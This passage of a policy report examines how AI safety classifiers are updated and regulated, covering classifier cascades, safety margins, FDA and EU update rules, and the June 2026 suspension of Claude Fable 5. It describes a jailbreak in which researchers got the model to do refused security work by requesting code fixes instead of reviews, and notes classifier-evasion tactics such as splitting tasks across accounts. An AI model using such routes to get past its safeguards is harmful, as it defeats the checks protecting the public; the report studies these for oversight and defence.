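The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious flaws, but it increased the computation the classifiers needed by half. To reduce that computation, the researchers then added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Only the stronger classifier can refuse, so the small one can raise many false alarms because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

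The last change used a linear probe to further reduce the computation needed for the first stage. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to give a high score when the content is harmful. It needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

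A single odd word could raise the probe's score, so the training averages scores over 16 tokens. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. One drawback for updating is that each new main model needs a new probe, because a probe fits the activations of only one model.

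| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (first design = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold cost reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which is about a 29-fold reduction relative to the first design. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

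The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, with the newer figure measured over a month of traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the first design, which would make the drop about a third. The two versions of the first design had different rules and thresholds, and the 0.38% figure came from a much smaller sample.

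Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over 1,736 hours. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight questions. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Earlier, experts outside the prize programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

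One serious flaw is also too little data to show that adding the probe made the system safer. If the system with the probe were as easy to break as the two-classifier system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about half the time. The evidence that the final system needs much less compute is far stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, set the questions, ran the contests and used language models to grade many of the answers. FAR.AI independently tested Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, which supports Anthropic's results, but it used no adaptive attacks.

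### The safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made its safety classifiers much stricter than before. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user whose request falls inside the margin usually gets a "fallback", an answer from a less capable model.

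Widening the margin blocks more harmless requests because harmful and harmless ones often look alike. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw in some code and a thief who wants to exploit it may both ask the model to find it. If the classifier blocks only requests that look clearly dangerous, it will miss a thief who sounds like a programmer. To catch the thief, Anthropic has to lower the threshold for blocking, which also blocks many programmers.

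Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both professionals and criminals do, such as developing exploits. The third category is low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of this work but blocks a large part of it as a safety margin. The classifiers should allow harmless work, such as debugging.

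The margin also reduces the damage from weak jailbreaks. A prompt that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. Such a prompt is a real bypass, but it may not give an attacker anything useful.

Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. If the classifier also blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, that is about 500 a day, or 84% of everything it blocks. At 0.38%, it blocks about 3,800 harmless requests a day, and at the prototype's 44%, about 440,000.

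This also explains why two stages help. If the first stage passes 5.5% of traffic to the second, it flags 55,000 requests a day. Nearly all of those flags are mistakes, but the second stage clears all but a few hundred, so most of the affected users never notice.

Suppose the company widens the margin in response to a new jailbreak. The classifier now catches 4 of the 5 harmful requests a day that it used to miss, but the share of harmless requests it blocks doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, or 500 more a day. That is 125 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one. This is a good trade if the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon, but not if they are for insults. Retraining on examples of the new jailbreak takes longer than widening the margin, but it is better if it teaches the classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

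Retraining can still increase false positives, though. The classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) earlier that month that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

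### An update that loosened a safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon, and its classifier couldn't yet separate requests for such help from ordinary ones reliably enough. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

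On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. The staff then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

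Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic plans to give researchers access by checking who they are, which a classifier can't do from the wording of a request.

The 85% figure measures the benefit to honest users. Anthropic gave no comparable number for how well the new classifier catches harmful requests, and wrote only that it would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A looser classifier may also let through old jailbreaks that failed only because the previous one blocked nearly everything. It would help reviewers if Anthropic repeated the old attacks on the new classifier and published the results next to the drop in fallbacks.

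Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards soon afterwards. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session, as Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell.

### Open-weight models and the limits of patching

All of this depends on Anthropic running the model on computers it controls. Every request passes through the current classifier, so a new one protects every user as soon as Anthropic deploys it. A developer can't protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model this way. A company that hosts such a model can add classifiers to its own service, but an attacker can run a copy without them. Downloaded copies keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models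 on Cyber?*

This matters more as open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), become more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the research group Epoch AI also found that the model could do serious harm. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

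How long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability from attackers depends partly on how soon an open-weight model catches up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity capabilities closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had used different tests to estimate a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2.

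The gap in general ability appears to be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index of many benchmarks on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's weights came out after Epoch AI's estimate, so the cybersecurity gap may have changed since October. Both comparisons use publicly available closed models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

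Raschka's data also show that an open-weight model overtook Fable 5 in general ability less than five months after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with the widest safety margin it had ever used. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download from 4 November, has a higher overall score. That score doesn't show that Kimi is as good at biology or hacking, the areas where Anthropic was most cautious.

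Defenders can use such a delay. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at building cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, and anyone who downloaded it could find any of those flaws that were still unrepaired.

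## Which updates need a new review: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Manufacturers of AI medical devices have less freedom to release updates than companies that retrain their own safety classifiers, which can often decide for themselves when a new version is good enough. Requiring approval for every update would delay fixes, but if updates never needed approval, the device would soon differ from the one regulators approved. Regulators therefore need a rule for which updates require a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union have similar rules, which depend largely on whether the manufacturer described the change in advance.

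### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process suits a hip implant better than an AI model, which developers can improve whenever they collect more data.

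Congress created an exception in December 2022, now § 360e–4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The device must remain "safe and effective without any change", so plans are for improvements that the device could do without. This condition matters a lot for attacks.

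The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's current edition (2025) keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance.
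- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

If the change itself causes a retrained version to miss a pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

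The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because small losses add up. Suppose a plan lets an update lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device flags. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, ten passing updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If it also applied the limit to the original device, no update that took sensitivity below 88% would pass.

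The guidance gives several hypothetical examples of changes that still need a new application. In one, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers retraining for higher sensitivity and use with more kinds of X-ray machine. The manufacturer then trains the model on the same images to detect collapsed lungs, which it does just as accurately. This change needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs. In another, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

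In a third example, a hospital monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and has to apply for a new review before advertising this. The manufacturer noticed this ability and wanted to sell it, but a general-purpose model can gain abilities that nobody was looking for, and tests written for a planned change would probably miss them.

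### A lung-scan model updated under its plan

IMVARIA's program Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA combined the old model with a newly trained one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program uses version 1.

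The update had to meet these limits:

- sensitivity above 30%
- specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears, above 80%
- for both measures, a loss of less than 10 percentage points compared with version 1, after allowing for statistical uncertainty

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
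|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The worst plausible losses, 1.2 and 0.5 points, are far smaller than 10, so version 2 passed. It found three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

Passing under these limits is weak evidence of improvement, since a version slightly worse than the first could also have met the 10-point margin. IMVARIA also tested the new version on the same patients as version 1. This avoided the cost of a new clinical study, and the team kept those patients out of the training data. But a developer who already knows how a model did on a set of patients may choose designs that happen to work well on those patients, and the risk grows each time the set is reused. FAR.AI's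 fixed list of jailbreaks has the same problem.

Few manufacturers have a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. Dabek and colleagues consider the low use a missed opportunity but don't know its cause. Because few plans are in use, there is little evidence yet on how much time they save.

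### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies strict rules to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight.

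Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, included in the initial assessment and documented.

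This is close to the FDA's approach but far less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. A provider that wrote only "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" could not be sure this was enough.

It is also unclear whether security fixes need a new review. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists changes relevant to cybersecurity among the unplanned changes that can require a new assessment. A patch that only closes a vulnerability seems to restore compliance, so reassessing it would make little sense. Retraining a model to resist an attack is harder to classify, because it can also change the model's answers to ordinary users. US manufacturers face a similar difficulty. FDA guidance from 2017 generally lets them make a change without a new application if it only strengthens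 cybersecurity, but retraining rarely affects security alone.

Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider of a high-risk system collects and analyses data on its performance throughout its life and checks that it still meets the Act's requirements. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, but monitoring could reveal a slow decline that incident reports miss. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation because manufacturers don't have to report it.

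An organisation also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

The rule is different for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 use computing power as the indicator. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and their duties then cover only the modification. This threshold spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own use from a provider's duties, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so someone who publishes a model modified this way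 would normally stay below the threshold.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the EU rules on updates do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply. The dates below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and Mills.

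| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| New bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, for example in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
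| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

No provider yet has to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification or monitor it under Article 72 of the EU AI Act. Medical devices are still subject to the EU's older Medical Device Regulation, which may also require a new assessment after an update. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would introduce change control plans like the FDA's, but only for changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply.

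The Act's transitional rule may also discourage updates. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. A provider can therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old system mostly as it is, even if a redesign would make it safer.

### When users can't tell what an update changed

An update can meet every formal requirement and still cause harm because the people who rely on the system don't know that it behaves differently. Ferrario and Hatherley call this update opacity. It occurs when even an expert user cannot explain why the new version responds differently from the old one to the same input.

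Their example is an invented system that helps hospital staff decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' CT scanners slightly changes the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases, and its overall accuracy improves a little. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer. Doctors had learned from experience when to trust the old version, and some of what they learned is now wrong. Suppose that four days later a doctor keeps a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about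 the change.

Sometimes nobody records what an update changed. In other cases the change is recorded in a technical file that a doctor has no time to open, or the doctor receives the information in a form only an engineer could use. Telling everyone about every update would not help, because users would soon ignore the notices.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for disclosure. The provider chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy and stability, and sorts the possible results into a few levels. A drop to a lower level leads to escalation, such as a rollback or a new assessment. Within a level, the provider calculates how far the current measurements, m(tᵢ), have moved from those at first release, m(t₀), and tells users if the distance exceeds a limit ε:

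disclose if Δ( m(t₀), m(tᵢ) ) > ε

The simplest distance Δ adds up the changes in all the measurements. Suppose the stroke system's accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93, and the share of patients over 75 for whom it recommends transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The distance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09. If the limit is 0.05, the distance exceeds it and the provider has to tell users. A doctor would see a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, while an auditor would get the full record.

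If the provider had measured only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would have heard nothing. The rule can detect changes only in what somebody thought to measure, and choosing what to measure is the difficult part. For example, both versions of Fibresolve flagged 63 of the 300 patients, so the share flagged did not change, but about ten patients got a different answer.

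The fixed baseline also causes a problem when a provider reverses an update. Suppose an update greatly changes the system's behaviour, and users hear about it and adapt. A year later, the provider discovers a flaw and restores the original version. The system now matches its first release, so the rule requires no notice, even though its behaviour has just changed sharply for users. Comparing each version with the last one users knew about would fix this.

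Disclosing changes to safeguards against attackers carries a risk that the stroke example lacks. A public notice explaining exactly what a retrained classifier now blocks would also help people who want to get around it. The separate levels of detail help here because ordinary users need to know that some harmless requests may fail, but only reviewers need the examples used in training.

### Can a regulator pre-approve a response to an attack?

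A change control plan can cover responses to new attacks even though nobody can list next year's jailbreaks in advance. The plan describes changes to the product, and the same change can defend against many different attacks. The FDA already lets manufacturers name triggers for retraining, such as a shift in the incoming data, and a confirmed new attack could be another trigger.

Suppose a regulator had to approve a chatbot protected by a safety classifier. The company might submit this plan:

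1. When staff confirm a new jailbreak, the company may retrain the classifier on examples of it. The main model, its tools and the written rules on what to block stay the same.
2. The new classifier must block at least 95% of fresh variants of the jailbreak. Against older attacks, it may do at most 1 percentage point worse than the original classifier.
3. It must block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.
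4. If no version passes within 24 hours, the company switches off the affected feature.

Software could run these tests within hours. If the classifier blocked 10 of 20,000 harmless requests, for example, the company could state with 95% confidence that the true rate of blocking harmless requests was below about 0.085%. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the retraining may need very few examples. The company would do most of its deciding before the attack, which would shorten the exposure window.

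The last step departs most from the FDA's model. Under an FDA plan, a version that fails its tests stays off the market and the old version stays in use. That is sensible for an optional improvement, because the law requires the old version to be safe without it. But after a successful attack, the old version is the one that attackers can break. A plan that covers only the fix would leave the old version running until the fix passes its tests, unless the regulator used another power, such as a recall. So a plan for attacks must also cover what happens to the current version.

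Fixed error limits can also block a worthwhile fix. Anthropic's retraining in June raised false positives, so a strict limit might have kept the new classifier out of service. The plan could allow a higher limit for, say, two weeks, after which the classifier would have to meet the normal limit or go to the regulator for a full review.

Even a good plan of this kind would leave many attacks uncovered. A classifier can't recognise some attacks, such as a harmful task that a user splits across several accounts so that each request looks innocent. An attacker can also adapt to the new classifier on the day it appears. The 95% test uses variants that the company wrote, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such results can mean little. The company could add a few hours of adaptive attacks to the protocol, which would catch the easiest ways around the fix but not those that take an expert weeks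 to find.

The plan should not cover changes to the product's abilities. If the company gives the chatbot access to email, or replaces the main model with a stronger one, the old error limits no longer correspond to the same amount of harm. Loosening a safeguard should also take a slower process than tightening one. A safeguard that is too tight mostly inconveniences users, who will complain, but one that is too loose may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

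The regulator could also limit how often the company uses the plan. Five retrainings in a month might all pass their tests, but needing so many would suggest that the classifier's design is failing, which is a good reason to reopen the approval.

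## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict it after a report of a jailbreak. Nobody had agreed in advance how to respond to such a report, so officials used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. It restored the model on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier, then proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

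### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had an unusually wide safety margin. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified government officials of the release several times beforehand and that they hadn't objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story published by iTnews, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

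On 10 June, a well-known jailbreaker claimed on X to have beaten the safeguards. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* treated this claim as the basis for the government's order. Later coverage points instead to a private report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that it normally refused to do. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior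 officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and didn't explain the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

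Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Breaking the rule could bring civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

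### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to her blog post, which Willison also quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

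Moussouris considers this normal behaviour for a coding assistant. A model can't repair a security flaw without recognising it, and defenders need the repair.

Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had given attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

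Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and Moussouris's reading of the report fits the result, so the claim is probably right about what the researchers saw. It's weaker evidence of what the bypass could do. A test using known and planted flaws can't show how Fable 5 would handle flaws that only a very strong model can find, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. If Fable 5 would repair whatever code a user supplied, the same request might have led it to flaws that Haiku couldn't find. Officials needed to know whether it would, and finding out would have required tests on harder code.

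The exploit demonstration also fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached only into the safety margin, because Anthropic's own list of categories puts exploit development among the high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. A script that confirms a known flaw is far from a weapon, and defenders write such scripts to check their repairs. Still, officials who saw Fable 5 produce one had some reason to think that a safeguard had failed.

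### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave a legal reason but no technical one. According to iTnews, he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Speaking to reporters, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

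An administration official also answered the point about weaker models, telling Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and the official's reasoning explains why that model stayed on sale anyway. The policy is coherent if the danger lies in what a model can do once its safeguards fail. In that case, though, a bypass that yields only what GPT-5.5 can do isn't evidence of the danger, and officials would need to show that the bypass could yield more.

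The government and Anthropic also quarrelled over who had access to Mythos. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for the earlier version, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

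This history helps explain why Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5. Fear that the technology would reach China explains its inclusion better than fear of jailbreaks does, because Mythos 5's vetted users already had most of what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Jassy's call may have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted to make.

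### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, and on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

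The legal question is whether Anthropic releases any technology when someone types a question into Fable 5. The user gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument would be enough. The deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

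Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

Even if a court upheld this power, it would be a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. The order restricted foreigners, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order removed the danger only because Anthropic couldn't apply it as written. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, it could have complied fully while leaving the bypass unrepaired and Fable 5 open to every US citizen.

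In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) traces the problem to governments now wanting to control access to abilities with a system built for controlling things. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The government therefore could not restrict Kimi K2.7, which had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples.

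### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for some users in a second letter, which reporters also saw. The exemption covered a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's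 Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the controls if circumstances changed.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

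Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, how it varied the wording, or how much false positives rose. The figure covers "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", so it doesn't show how well the classifier works against someone who knows about the fix and looks for a way around it.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so someone who repeated the Amazon experiment might get much the same result. The new classifier makes attackers' work harder only if Fable 5 would have gone on to do something that Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic had played down that possibility, and if it was right about the bypass, the fix mainly inconvenienced programmers.

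The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a judgement by the department that had restricted it, so CAISI's own wording and test results would be better evidence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, which Anthropic's post doesn't claim. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it counts against the original decision, because it covers the safeguards that Fable 5 had on 12 June.

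CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that before the release the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained on 12 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. These accounts are compatible because a jailbreak may work in long conversations and still cover only a narrow range of requests.

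### The government as a review body

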